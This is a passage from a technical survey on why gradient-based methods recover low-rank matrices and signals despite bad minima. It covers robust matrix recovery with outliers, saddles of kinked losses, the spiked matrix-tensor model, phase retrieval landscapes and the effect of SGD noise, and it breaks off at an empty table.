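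The theorem does not assume a small start, but it requires so many measurements that only one matrix fits them. For Gaussian measurements, the number required is on the order of n⁴ even at the most favourable search rank, while an n × n matrix has only n² entries. The result is about speed, and leaves open whether weight normalisation picks the right fit when data are scarce.

The same limitation applies to the 2026 result of Chen, Zhang and Zhang on rectangular matrices, where the number of measurements must grow like r²(d₁ + d₂). For a full-size factor, this exceeds the number of entries. They factor the candidate as UVᵀ, add a penalty that keeps the two factors balanced, and allow noise. From a start close to M*, the error falls like 1/t until it reaches the noise level, and they give a noiseless example where it falls no faster. Without the balancing penalty, convergence can be faster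 from an uneven start. For example, if the target is zero and u and v obey u̇ = −uv² and v̇ = −vu², then u² − v² stays constant, and the smaller of the two decays exponentially.

As the first section described, normalised gradient descent selects among the minima of (xy − 1)² from almost any starting point. Josz's proof tracks the imbalance x² − y². Each step of length a from a point off the curve xy = 1 multiplies the imbalance by 1 − a²/(x² + y²). The imbalance therefore tends to zero if the squares of the step lengths add up to infinity, which happens when the k-th step length is proportional to 1/√k or shrinks more slowly. The bias comes from the finite length of the steps. However, all the minima in this example give the same product xy = 1, so the method selects only between factorisations of one answer, whereas recovery from few measurements requires a selection between different matrices.

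## Corrupted measurements: converging to a truth that is not a local minimum

With exact data, M* has zero loss, so it is a global minimum. It may no longer be one when some measurements are grossly wrong. If the factor also has more columns than it needs, M* may not even be a local minimum, yet a simple descent method can still find it.

The data are now yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩ + sᵢ, where most of the sᵢ are zero and the rest, the outliers, can have any size. A failed sensor or a shadow across a photographed face can produce such errors. Suppose M* is the 3 × 3 matrix of ones and someone records its last entry as 3:

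| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The rank-one matrix xxᵀ with the smallest squared error has x ≈ (0.82, 0.82, 1.63), which gets all nine entries wrong. The usual remedy is to add up absolute errors instead:

f(X) = (1/m) Σᵢ |⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − yᵢ|

In the example, the loss at x = (1, 1, 1) is 2 (leaving out the factor 1/m), all of it from the wrong entry. Moving x₃ slightly towards the wrong value raises the loss on the other entries by about twice as much as it lowers it on that one, and (1, 1, 1) is a strict local minimum.

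This loss has a kink wherever a measurement fits exactly. The subgradient method moves against

(1/m) Σᵢ sign(⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)(Aᵢ + Aᵢᵀ)X

and at a kink it may replace the sign by any number between −1 and 1. A huge error therefore pulls no harder than a tiny one, but the slope also doesn't fade near a minimum. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Robust Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*, give the example of |x| with a fixed step of 0.02. From 0.01, the iterate jumps between 0.01 and −0.01 forever, so the steps have to shrink.

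They proved that every global minimum recovers M* if the rank is known, fewer than half of the measurements are outliers, and there are enough Gaussian measurements (order nr). The loss also rises at least in proportion to the distance from the correct factors. The subgradient method with geometrically shrinking steps converges linearly if it starts close enough to those factors. In this setting, the shape of the loss explains the local convergence.

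### A small start and any share of outliers

Ma and Fattahi (2022), in *Global Convergence of Sub-gradient Method for Robust Matrix Recovery*, removed both the known rank and the limit of one half. In their model, each Gaussian measurement is an outlier with probability p, for any p below 1, and the outliers come from a distribution with mean zero. The theorem needs

m of order q⁴nr*²/(1 − p)²

up to logarithms, where q is again the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*. The search rank does not appear. The start is α times a matrix built from the leading eigenvectors of (1/m) Σᵢ sign(yᵢ)Aᵢ, and the step sizes shrink geometrically. The final error is about nα², with a slightly smaller power of α, so a smaller start gives a more accurate answer.

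The method tolerates even 90% outliers. A very large outlier determines the sign of its own term, and this sign does not depend on Aᵢ, so such terms average out to zero. The exact measurements contribute, on average, a matrix in the direction of the error XXᵀ − M*. The sum therefore still points in that direction for any p below 1, though outliers make it weaker. Going from 10% to 90% outliers multiplies the required number of measurements by 81. An adversary who could choose the errors in more than half of the measurements would defeat any method by making those measurements agree with a different low-rank matrix.

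Since the direction is nearly right, the run resembles gradient descent on the fully observed squared loss. A small initialization then favours low rank for the reasons given in the previous section. Ma and Fattahi compared two initializations that differed only in scale, α = 10⁻¹⁵ and α = 1. The smaller one led to M*, while the larger one led to a wrong matrix of high rank with a strictly lower loss, so M* was not the global minimum in that experiment.

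### Better fits next to the truth

In *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Low-rank Matrix Recovery?*, Ma and Fattahi (2023) proved that M* is often not a local minimum, so better fits exist arbitrarily close to it. In the 3 × 3 example, adding a second column (0, 0, γ) to X next to the correct (1, 1, 1) changes only the last entry of XXᵀ, from 1 to 1 + γ², and the loss falls from 2 to 2 − γ². At γ = √2 the fit is perfect and includes the recording error.

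With Gaussian measurements, every entry of XXᵀ affects every measurement, so such a change also has a cost. The proof compares the two:

1. A true solution, meaning any X with XXᵀ = M*, has rank r*. After a rotation, r − r* of its columns are zero. Filling them with a small matrix U of size γ changes XXᵀ by exactly UUᵀ, whose size is at most γ².

2. The exact measurements no longer fit. For a U chosen without reference to them, this raises the loss by at most γ² with high probability.

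3. An outlier's error shrinks if ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ has the same sign as sᵢ. The sum of the roughly pm matrices Aᵢ that belong to outliers, each multiplied by the sign of sᵢ, is √(pm) times a new Gaussian matrix. Aligning U with the leading eigenvectors of that matrix saves about √(pn(r − r*)/m)·γ², up to a constant.

4. The saving exceeds the cost when m is below a constant times pn(r − r*).

The loss then falls by an amount of order γ² within distance γ of every true solution. If the share of outliers is fixed below one half and r is at least 2r*, there are three ranges, up to constants:

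| Gaussian measurements | What the true solutions are |
|---|---|
| Fewer than nr* | No method can recover M* |
| Between nr* and nr | Strict saddles |
| More than nr | Global minima |

"Strict saddle" here means a critical point of the kinked loss next to which the loss falls quadratically, since second derivatives may not exist.

For a rectangular matrix UVᵀ, some true solutions in the middle range aren't even critical points. A spare column of U can be zero while the matching column of V is large. A small change of size γ to that column of U then changes the product in proportion to γ instead of γ², so the loss can also fall linearly in γ. The balanced true solutions, where neither factor has rank above r*, are still strict saddles.

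Ma and Fattahi show that in matrix completion, a single diagonal entry recorded too high is enough to stop every true solution from being a local minimum, even if every entry is observed and r is only r* + 1. Changing one diagonal entry affects no other measurement, as in the 3 × 3 example. For rectangular completion, their result requires r > 2r* and does not cover very unbalanced factors. If a singular vector of M* has only one nonzero entry, no true solution of bounded size is a critical point, even when r = r* and the whole matrix is observed.

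In their tests on 40 × 40 matrices of rank 2 with search rank 40, the subgradient method nevertheless converged from a small random start to a true solution in sensing and completion, for both symmetric and rectangular problems. In the rectangular problems, the product of two factors with 40 columns each can equal any 40 × 40 matrix, so for up to 1,600 measurements some factors fit the outliers perfectly. The journal version is titled *Can Learning Be Explained by Local Optimality in Robust Low-Rank Matrix Recovery?*, and its abstract gives "a strong negative answer".

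### How a saddle can attract

For a smooth loss, gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. Kinks change this. Cai, Lai and Li (2026), in *Global convergence of the subgradient method for robust signal recovery*, have an example with two variables. The data are the exact entries of uuᵀ for u = (0, 1), and the loss is

f(x) = ½(x₁² + 2|x₁x₂| + |x₂² − 1|).

The loss's only critical points are the origin and the two correct answers, (0, 1) and (0, −1). At the origin the curvature along x₂ is −1, so a smooth loss would push x₂ away from zero. But this loss includes the term |x₁x₂|, which pushes x₂ towards zero with strength |x₁|, while the negative curvature pushes it away with strength only |x₂|. When |x₁| is sufficiently larger than |x₂|, the term drives x₂ to zero and holds it there, and x₁ then shrinks until the run reaches the origin.

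Cai and colleagues prove that this happens from every start with |x₂| < |x₁|/3, if no step size exceeds 1/4 and the step sizes sum to infinity. In the limit of small steps, the boundary near the origin is |x₂| = (√2 − 1)|x₁|, so starts there converge to the saddle from a quarter of all directions. A random start therefore fails with positive probability, even though the loss has no spurious local minimum.

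Researchers call a strict saddle *active* if it lies on a smooth surface along which the loss is smooth and has negative curvature, while the loss rises sharply away from the surface. The sharp rise pushes the iterate onto the surface, where it escapes as it would from a smooth saddle. Randomly started or slightly perturbed methods provably escape active saddles. The origin in the example is not active. The loss doesn't rise sharply in any direction there, so the surface would have to be the whole plane, but the loss has kinks and so isn't smooth on the plane.

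The same thing can happen at the truth. In the 3 × 3 example with two columns, let the rows of X be

(cos θ, sin θ), (cos θ, −sin θ) and (1/cos θ, 0).

At θ = 0 this is a true solution. For other small θ, the loss is 2 + 4 sin²θ − tan²θ, or about 2 + 3θ², so descent along this family leads back to the truth. Kinks in the loss keep a run on the family: if the third row turns towards one of the other two, its product with that row rises above 1, and the resulting error turns it back. In the limit of small steps, a run that starts from a tiny random change to the true solution is calculated to return to a true solution with probability 1/6. Otherwise it leaves in the direction that fits the wrong entry.

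Ma and Fattahi conjectured that true solutions that are not minima may be non-active saddles of this kind. They tested this on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, using a factor with 20 columns and 90 measurements, about 10% of them outliers. They started the subgradient method at a true solution plus Gaussian noise of variance 5 × 10⁻⁵ in each entry, a total displacement of about 0.14. A substantial share of the runs converged to a true solution at a linear rate. Runs in the rectangular case, with 170 measurements, behaved similarly.

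Their saddle theorem does not cover the 90-measurement case, because at 10% outliers it requires m to be at most 34. But M* is not a local minimum there either. The loss is a convex function of XXᵀ, and some matrix fits all the data perfectly, so the loss starts falling immediately along the straight line from M* to that matrix. Since X has 20 columns, each matrix on the line near M* has a factor near the true solution.

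The conjecture still appears to be open for random measurements. In robust principal component analysis, every entry is observed but some are grossly wrong. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (Gong, Lai and Ma, 2026) studies this problem with outliers in random positions, considering true solutions whose two factors both have rank r*. These solutions are sharp local minima when the search rank equals r* and strict saddles when it is larger. This result does not determine whether the saddles attract the algorithm's iterates.

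### What the shrinking step contributes

A run can converge to a saddle even if the saddle does not attract. Geometrically shrinking steps have a finite sum, so a run covers only a limited amount of gradient-flow time. If the spare columns start at 10⁻¹⁵ and grow exponentially, the run may end before they matter. The 2022 theorem is consistent with this, because its final error depends on α and it does not cover what would happen if the steps stopped shrinking. The runs started near the truth are better evidence of attraction, because their spare columns began at a visible size and had to shrink for the error to become tiny.

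*Rank Overspecified Robust Matrix Recovery* (2021) also reports that its schedule of shrinking steps prevented overfitting in overparameterised problems. The start and the schedule may therefore both contribute, but comparing α = 10⁻¹⁵ with α = 1 isolates only the effect of the start.

Steps proportional to 1/k, by contrast, have an infinite sum, so the iterates cannot stop short of the truth just because the steps shrink too fast. Cai and colleagues prove that if these steps are small enough and u has no zero entries, the subgradient method reaches u or −u from almost every start. Their result covers only exact, fully observed data and a factor with one column, so the truth is a global minimum. Earlier work had shown that this loss has no spurious local minima, but existing theorems on escaping saddles did not apply to some of its critical points, so the proof had to follow the iterates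 themselves.

In the overparameterised experiments with outliers, M* is not a local minimum, so the path of the algorithm must be part of the explanation for its success. Sampling noise plays no part, because each step uses all the measurements. These results do not show that ordinary SGD on the squared loss would also converge to the true matrix when nearby matrices fit the measurements better, because it has a different loss, different steps and usually a different starting point.

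## Gradient descent among exponentially many bad minima: a spiked tensor and phase retrieval

Yalcin and colleagues constructed matrix completion problems in which the loss had exponentially many bad minima and almost every random start ended at one. Statistical physicists have studied another problem with exponentially many bad minima, but there gradient flow from a random start appears to avoid them all.

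In this problem, the spiked matrix-tensor model, a hidden vector z of length 1 with n entries appears in two sets of noisy data:

Yᵢⱼ = √n zᵢzⱼ + noise of variance Δ₂

Tᵢⱼₖ = √(2n) zᵢzⱼzₖ + noise of variance Δ₃

Y is a rank-one matrix plus noise. T is its counterpart with three indices, a tensor of order p = 3 (the model also allows larger p). A typical zᵢ has size 1/√n, so the signal in each entry is far smaller than the noise, and z can be recovered only by combining the entries. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) studied gradient flow on the squared error for both Y and T, with the candidate x also confined to length 1.

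The natural measure of progress is the overlap u = xᵀz, which is 1 at the truth and about 1/√n at a random start. Up to a constant, the average loss at overlap u is −nQ(u), with

Q(u) = u²/(2Δ₂) + u³/(3Δ₃).

The noise adds random fluctuations to this smooth slope. The covariance of the fluctuations at two points x and x′ is nQ(xᵀx′), so the same function Q describes both the pull towards z and the roughness of the loss. Near u = 0 the cubic term is negligible, so the tensor adds roughness there but almost no pull.

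### Counting minima

The Kac-Rice formula gives the average number of critical points of a random function. For a function g of one variable, one can count the zeros by integrating |g′(x)| over all x where |g(x)| is below a tiny ε, then dividing by 2ε. A crossing with slope 3 occupies an interval of length 2ε/3, so integrating |g′| = 3 over it gives 2ε, and the division counts the crossing once. In n dimensions, the gradient replaces g and the determinant of the Hessian replaces g′. To count only minima, the average includes only points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

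The result has the form e^(nΣ), and physicists call the exponent Σ the complexity. Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues proved a formula for Σ at each overlap and each value of the loss. When the matrix noise is high, all minima have overlap near zero. As the noise falls, minima close to the truth appear as well, and then the minima near zero overlap disappear.

The average number of minima can be much larger than the typical number, because a rare instance with a huge number of minima can dominate the average. If one instance in a thousand has a million minima and the others have none, the average is 1,000. At zero overlap, though, a non-rigorous calculation of the typical number agrees with the average.

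### Why the first minima a run meets turn into saddles

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, explained how gradient flow can succeed while bad minima remain. At a critical point with zero overlap, the Hessian is

√Q″(1) · (W + tI − θeeᵀ), with θ = Q″(0)/√Q″(1).

W is a random symmetric matrix that comes from the noise, and for large n its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The vector e points towards z. The number t is larger at critical points with lower loss.

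1. Leave out the term −θeeᵀ for now. The lowest eigenvalue is then √Q″(1)(t − 2), so a critical point is a minimum only if t is at least 2.

2. Critical points become more numerous as the loss rises and t falls. The most numerous minima are therefore the ones with the highest loss, at t = 2. They are also the flattest, with a lowest curvature of exactly zero.

3. A random start has a higher loss still, so descent should meet these minima first. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues take it as a working hypothesis, borrowed from the physics of glasses, that these minima have the largest basins.

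4. The term −θeeᵀ can push one eigenvalue out below the rest. An isolated eigenvalue at −y, with y above 2, must satisfy θ · eᵀ(W + yI)⁻¹e = 1. For large n, the factor eᵀ(W + yI)⁻¹e equals (y − √(y² − 4))/2, which is 1 at y = 2 and falls as y grows. A solution therefore exists only if θ > 1, and it is y = θ + 1/θ.

5. At t = 2 the lowest curvature was already zero, so the isolated eigenvalue is negative as soon as it appears. Its eigenvector has a definite overlap with z. The minimum has become a saddle with one way down, towards the signal.

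Step 4 is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The condition θ = 1, or Q″(0) = √Q″(1), is the predicted threshold for gradient flow. For p = 3, Q″(u) = 1/Δ₂ + 2u/Δ₃, so the condition is

(1/Δ₂)² = 1/Δ₂ + 2/Δ₃.

With Δ₃ = 1 this gives 1/Δ₂ = 2. The threshold is 1 if the tensor is pure noise (Δ₃ → ∞) and rises to 5 if the tensor is very accurate (Δ₃ = 0.1). More accurate tensor data therefore make the problem harder for gradient flow from a random start, because near that start they make the loss rougher without steering the flow toward the signal.

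Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the equations for gradient flow in the limit of infinite n at four values of 1/Δ₂, with Δ₃ = 1. The values of θ and the curvature in the table follow from the formulas above.

| 1/Δ₂ | θ | Isolated curvature at the highest minima | Bad minima at zero overlap | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | none | yes | stays on a plateau |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | none | yes | stays on a plateau |
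| 2.3 | 1.11 | −0.02 | yes | leaves the plateau and finds z |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −0.10 | no | leaves sooner and finds z |

The plateaus lie at the loss predicted for t = 2. The negative curvature is slight compared with the largest curvature at the same point, which is about 8.3 at 1/Δ₂ = 2.3. A run therefore spends a long time near the saddle before it moves towards z.

### How many minima remain, and for how long

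The complexity formula also shows what happens to the deeper minima. (The printed formula has the wrong sign on the tensor's energy term. The calculation here uses a minus, as in the density from which the formula is derived.) A deeper minimum has t above 2 and becomes a saddle only when θ + 1/θ exceeds t. For Δ₃ = 1, the critical points typical of the lowest loss become saddles at 1/Δ₂ ≈ 2.06. A few others, with a slightly higher loss but a larger t, remain minima until about 2.19. Even then, a small fraction of the critical points are minima by chance, and there are so many critical points that the average number of minima at zero overlap stops growing exponentially only at about 2.46. Gradient flow should therefore succeed between 2 and 2.46 even though bad minima exist.

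The number of bad minima grows exponentially with n, but the rate can be small. At 1/Δ₂ = 2 the complexity is ½ ln(4/3) − 1/7, or about 0.00098. Ignoring slower-growing factors, this gives about three bad minima for n = 1,000 and 10²⁸ for n = 65,535, the size Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used to check their equations.

The mechanism also depends on n being large. In the 2 × 2 examples, a strict bad minimum has a basin of positive area, so some random starts fall into it. According to Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, the probability that a random start in the spiked model lies in the basin of one of the deeper minima tends to zero as n grows.

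They support the threshold with two separate arguments, the first of which is the Hessian calculation. In the second, they follow the dynamics directly. They give a run a tiny overlap with z once it has settled near the plateau and check whether the overlap grows. This yields the same condition, which matches thresholds the earlier 2019 paper estimated numerically. But both arguments use the methods of theoretical physics, and the authors call the threshold a conjecture from the mathematical point of view.

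### Phase retrieval with plenty of measurements

Phase retrieval is closer to the problems in the earlier sections. The data are yᵢ = (aᵢᵀz)² for i = 1 to m, and the factored loss is the sum of ((aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)². The measurements are rank-one, so RIP would require on the order of n² of them even with Gaussian vectors aᵢ.

With infinitely many real Gaussian measurements and z of length 1, the average of ¼((aᵀx)² − (aᵀz)²)² has gradient

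(3‖x‖² − 1)x − 2(zᵀx)z.

Its critical points are z and −z, the origin, and every x perpendicular to z with ‖x‖² = 1/3. At the perpendicular points the curvature towards z is −2, so they are strict saddles.

*A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2016) proved that the same holds for finite data. With at least Cn log³n complex Gaussian measurements, for some constant C, the loss with high probability has no spurious local minima and has negative curvature at every saddle. Later work lowered the requirement to order n log n. *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2026) recovers that result from a condition not stated in terms of Gaussian vectors.

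McRae's condition also shows where the logarithm comes from. It limits the largest eigenvalue L of

(1/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ,

which would be 3 with unlimited real Gaussian data. The largest of the yᵢ is about 2 ln m, and ‖aᵢ‖² is about n, so this single measurement can contribute about 2n ln m/m to L. To keep that contribution below a fixed constant, m must grow like n log n.

### The path from a random start

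The theorem of Sun and colleagues implies that gradient descent from a random start converges to z or −z, but gives no useful bound on how long plain descent takes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, provided one by following the path. Split the iterate into a part of size α along z and a perpendicular part of size β. With unlimited data, one step of size η multiplies

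α by 1 + 3η(1 − α² − β²)

β by 1 + η(1 − 3α² − 3β²).

The first multiplier exceeds the second by exactly 2η at every step, so the part along z keeps growing relative to the rest. For n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, a typical start has α = 0.03 and β = 1. The perpendicular part first shrinks towards 1/√3, its size at the saddles, while α begins to grow. After 19 steps α is larger than β, and gradient descent then converges quickly.

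With finite data these formulas hold only approximately, and only where x depends little on any individual measurement. Chen and colleagues prove that the iterates stay in this small region. They use the leave-one-out argument from matrix completion and add comparison runs in which the sign of each aᵢ's component along z is replaced by a random one. If m is at least Cn log¹³m, plain gradient descent reaches relative accuracy ε in on the order of log n + log(1/ε) steps. The factor log¹³m is so large that the theorem is vacuous at ordinary sizes, but in their experiments 10n measurements were enough, and runs with up to 1,000 unknowns reached five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

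General theorems on escaping saddles give much weaker bounds here. For perturbed gradient descent the bound is about n³ steps, or a billion for n = 1,000, because it depends on the largest curvature anywhere in the space, which is of order n. Gradient descent never reaches the regions where the curvature is that large, and after the first few steps it moves steadily away from the saddles. So even when the landscape is benign, explaining the speed requires analysing the path.

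### Fewer measurements

In 2020 it was not known whether gradient descent from a random start succeeds with m proportional to n, without a logarithmic factor. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues studied this question in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), using the quartic loss and confining x to a sphere. They also ran gradient descent on shuffled data, which contain no signal, to measure the loss at the high minima where descent gets stuck.

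With n = 16,384, runs on the real data approached the same loss. At 6 measurements per unknown they stayed there, at 12 only some runs succeeded, and at 18 and 24 they soon left and found the signal. In a smaller example with n = 2,048, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian separated from the others just as the run reached the plateau, as in the spiked model.

An approximate calculation gave a threshold of 13.8 measurements per unknown in the limit of infinitely many unknowns. But in tests with up to 8,192 unknowns, a large fraction of runs succeeded at much lower ratios, generally below 7, and the researchers could not explain the gap.

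Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization*, studied when the Hessian acquires a direction towards the signal along the descent path. For some ratios m/n, this direction exists early in the run and disappears later. While it exists, the overlap with the signal grows exponentially from its initial size of about 1/√n. To become of order one, the overlap needs to grow only 23-fold for n = 512 but 1,000-fold for n = 1,000,000, and the direction may disappear before then. This is a likely reason why moderate-sized problems are easier than the theory for infinite n predicts.

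### The 2026 map of the phase-retrieval landscape

Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, gave the most detailed account so far of where the minima are and which ones stop gradient descent. They changed the loss for each measurement to

((aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)² / (0.01 + yᵢ), with x and z both of length 1.

The denominator turns the error into a relative one, so a rare large measurement no longer dominates. As a function of aᵢᵀx, the numerator can have curvature as low as −4yᵢ, which has no lower limit, but after the division the curvature is always above −4.

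This loss is not Gaussian, so counting its minima is harder than in the spiked model. Maillard and colleagues express the count in terms of the joint distribution of the predicted values aᵢᵀx and the true values aᵢᵀz. They get an upper bound on the number of minima by including all critical points where only a vanishing fraction of the curvatures are negative and the curvature towards z is nonnegative. Without the condition on the curvature towards z, the bound at zero overlap would stay positive for every finite ratio m/n. They then calculate separately whether a typical point of each kind has an isolated negative eigenvalue.

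| Measurements per unknown | Prediction at zero overlap |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | The minima with the highest loss become unstable towards z |
| about 4 | The most numerous minima become unstable |
| 4.39 | The minima with the lowest loss become unstable |
| 7.49 | The upper bound rules out all minima |

They compared these predictions with full-batch gradient descent on 512 unknowns, using a step size of 0.0002 and between 1,000 and 2,400 runs for each setting. To remove the advantage that small problems have, they held the overlap at zero for up to 60,000 steps, then let the run continue unconstrained for up to 108,000 more. They counted a run as successful if the absolute value of its final overlap was above 0.99.

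The success rate passed one half near the point where the most numerous minima were predicted to become unstable. This agrees with the transition near 4 that Bonnaire and colleagues found for the same loss. The failed runs ended at losses close to those predicted for the most numerous minima, and their Hessian eigenvalues followed the predicted distribution even in its tails. At these minima, the fitted values aᵢᵀx closely follow the true values in size even though x has no overlap with z, so a wrong vector can fit much of the data.

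Holding the overlap at zero tests the theory for large n, but it requires knowing z, so no one could use it for recovery. Maillard and colleagues note that this constraint moves the transition to considerably higher ratios, so ordinary runs with 512 unknowns need fewer measurements than the table suggests.

### Where theory and simulation part

Maillard and colleagues say that gradient descent succeeds near 4 measurements per unknown, well before 7.49 and while exponentially many minima remain. They acknowledge that the minima actually disappear before 7.49, which is only an upper bound. Their instability calculation suggests that the typical points counted above 4.39 are saddles. At 6.5, for instance, the bound still allows exponentially many minima, but the typical point has a negative eigenvalue.

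Rarer stable minima could exist in that range, as they do in the spiked model between 2.19 and 2.46, and Maillard and colleagues leave this possibility for later work. The claim that gradient descent succeeds despite bad minima is therefore well supported only from about 4 to 4.39. Even there, a positive average count does not prove that a typical instance has any bad minima.

Maillard and colleagues report a clearer mismatch when descent starts from a point that already overlaps with z. It then succeeds with fewer measurements than the theory predicts. Failed runs end with a larger overlap than they started with, and using the final overlap in the comparison reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. They suspect finite-size effects and the use of average instead of typical counts of minima. They also cannot compute the basins of attraction, so it remains a hypothesis that the most numerous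 minima are the ones that matter.

*The global landscape of phase retrieval II* (2021) supports the broad outline with a proof that, for a quotient loss of this kind, no spurious local minima remain once m is at least Cn, with probability at least 1 − e^(−cm). The constant C is unspecified, so the theorem does not establish whether the change comes at m/n = 4, 7 or a much larger ratio.

It is not yet known whether the quartic loss has a benign landscape in the range between n and n log n. McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, cites numerical evidence and heuristic arguments that it does, but also a result showing that standard proof methods fail. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* describes the same range as seemingly unfavourable.

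### Removing the minima with extra columns

Replacing x by a factor X with r columns offers another way to avoid the logarithm. If the measurements detect errors as well as ideal real Gaussian ones do, McRae's condition for a benign landscape reduces to

L < r + 3.

One column is enough even when L is slightly above its ideal value of 3. If m is only a constant times n, a single large measurement can raise L to order log n, but increasing the search rank to order log n compensates for this.

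As the section on extra columns explained, a wider factor can reach high-rank errors that the measurements barely detect. Phase retrieval largely avoids this problem. The error XXᵀ − zzᵀ splits into a low-rank part and a positive semidefinite part H. Every measurement aᵢᵀHaᵢ of H is at least zero, so these measurements cannot cancel, and their average is close to the trace of H. The measurements therefore detect H whatever its rank. McRae combines this with a bound for the low-rank part to prove recovery from order n Gaussian measurements with order log n columns. In a test with 50 unknowns and few measurements, all 100 runs with three columns recovered z, while runs with one or two columns failed on some of the same instances.

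The amplitude loss needs even fewer columns. It compares |aᵢᵀx| with √yᵢ instead of comparing their squares, so large measurements carry less weight. McRae's second paper shows that with this loss and order n measurements, a constant number of columns is enough, even for a class of random vectors broader than Gaussian ones. The loss has kinks, but a smooth reformulation has nearly the same guarantee.

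Real instruments do not produce independent Gaussian measurements. In coded diffraction, a mask changes the light from the object in a random pattern, and a detector records the n intensities of its Fourier transform, so the measurements from one mask depend on one another. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* proves that with order log n masks and order log⁵(2n) columns, the quartic loss has a benign landscape with high probability. This is the first such guarantee for this model that its authors know of. But even if the constant multiplying log⁵(2n) is 1, the number of columns is smaller than n only above about 500,000 unknowns, so for smaller images the theorem does not reduce the number of variables below that of the full matrix.

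### Landscape or algorithm?

The loss alone determines whether a high minimum has turned into a saddle, but this matters for recovery only because gradient flow from a random start reaches those points before it reaches the deeper minima. In the spiked model with 1/Δ₂ = 2.1, a run started in one of the remaining bad minima would stay there, while a random start should find z. This dependence on the start suggests that successful runs find z because they follow a favourable path. Sampling noise plays no part, since these runs use full gradients.

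Approximate message passing, an iterative method designed for problems with random data, can find the signal in the spiked model once 1/Δ₂ exceeds 1, whereas gradient flow needs 1/Δ₂ to exceed 2 when Δ₃ = 1. *Passed & Spurious* also analyses a version of message passing that minimises the same loss as gradient flow and succeeds over a strictly larger range. The high minima therefore obstruct gradient flow but not every method that minimises this loss. The same paper finds that gradient flow slows down drastically even in part of the range where no bad minima remain.

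The landscape also depends on how the problem is formulated, even when the measurements and the vector to recover stay the same. With order n Gaussian measurements, the quotient loss is provably benign with one column, and the quartic loss is provably benign with order log n columns. It is not known whether the quartic loss is benign with one column.

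## Does the sampling noise do the work? SGD against full-batch descent

The runs in the last section used every measurement at every step, as did many of the successful runs before them. Sampling noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may still help SGD succeed where full-batch descent would fail. To test this, we have to keep the loss and the distribution of starting points the same and change only the batches.

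### Descent on a smoothed loss

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, explain how noise could make bad minima irrelevant. Write the SGD step as xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(∇f(xₜ) + ωₜ), where the noise ωₜ has mean zero, and follow the point that the full gradient alone would have reached, yₜ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ). SGD never computes this point. But xₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηωₜ, so

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηωₜ − η∇f(yₜ − ηωₜ).

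Averaging over the noise removes the middle term and leaves a gradient descent step on g(y) = 𝔼 f(y − ηω), the original loss averaged over a neighbourhood of y. A larger step or stronger noise widens the neighbourhood, and minima much narrower than it disappear from g.

Their condition for escape is that, for some target x* and some c > 0,

⟨−∇g(y), x* − y⟩ ≥ c‖x* − y‖²

at every y the run can reach. In words, the downhill direction of the smoothed loss always points at least partly towards x*. If the noise is bounded and the step small enough, SGD then comes close to x* and stays there for a long time, with probability at least one half. The target need not be the global minimum of f.

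A rippled parabola shows how this works:

f(y) = y²/2 + ½ cos 5y.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise of width s multiplies the cosine term by exp(−12.5s²) and otherwise only adds a constant. The curvature becomes 1 − 12.5 exp(−12.5s²) cos 5y, which is nonnegative for every y when s exceeds about 0.45.

| Smoothing width s | Remaining ripple | Minima of the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | ±0.58 (global), ±1.73 (spurious) |
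| 0.2 | 61% | ±0.55 |
| 0.3 | 32% | ±0.50 |
| 0.45 | 8% | 0 |

The spurious minima vanish at s ≈ 0.19, well before the smoothed loss becomes convex. Once it is convex, its only minimum is at 0, a local maximum of f.

Noise this strong also prevents the run from settling. With step size 0.1, a width of 0.45 requires gradient noise with standard deviation 4.5, and the iterate then wanders about 1 unit on either side of zero. Shrinking the step afterwards lets the iterate settle into a nearby minimum, most likely one of the two global ones. Kleinberg and colleagues do the same with their own spiky function, restarting SGD in stages with less and less noise.

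Their theorem is too loose to be useful for the rippled parabola. It limits the step size to c/L², where L = 13.5 is the largest curvature of f. For Gaussian-like noise, it then guarantees only that the iterate comes within a certain radius of zero, and that radius is more than 40, whereas all the critical points of f lie within 2.5 of zero.

### Noise that depends on the fit

In the rippled parabola, the noise is equally strong everywhere. In matrix recovery with exact data, each measurement's gradient is proportional to its residual, so the noise vanishes at the true matrix but usually not at a spurious minimum. SGD can therefore converge to the true matrix without shrinking its step size.

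This could favour the truth, because a run can leave a wrong answer but not the right one. Whether it does depends on details that the loss does not determine. The loss ‖𝒜(E)‖² stays the same at every x if we replace two measurement matrices A₁ and A₂ by (A₁ + A₂)/√2 and (A₁ − A₂)/√2, since (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2 = a² + b². Full-batch descent takes exactly the same path before and after the change, but the single-measurement gradients differ. Here they are for the 2 × 2 example of Zhang and colleagues, at the bad point (0, 1/√2):

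| | First gradient | Second gradient | Third gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
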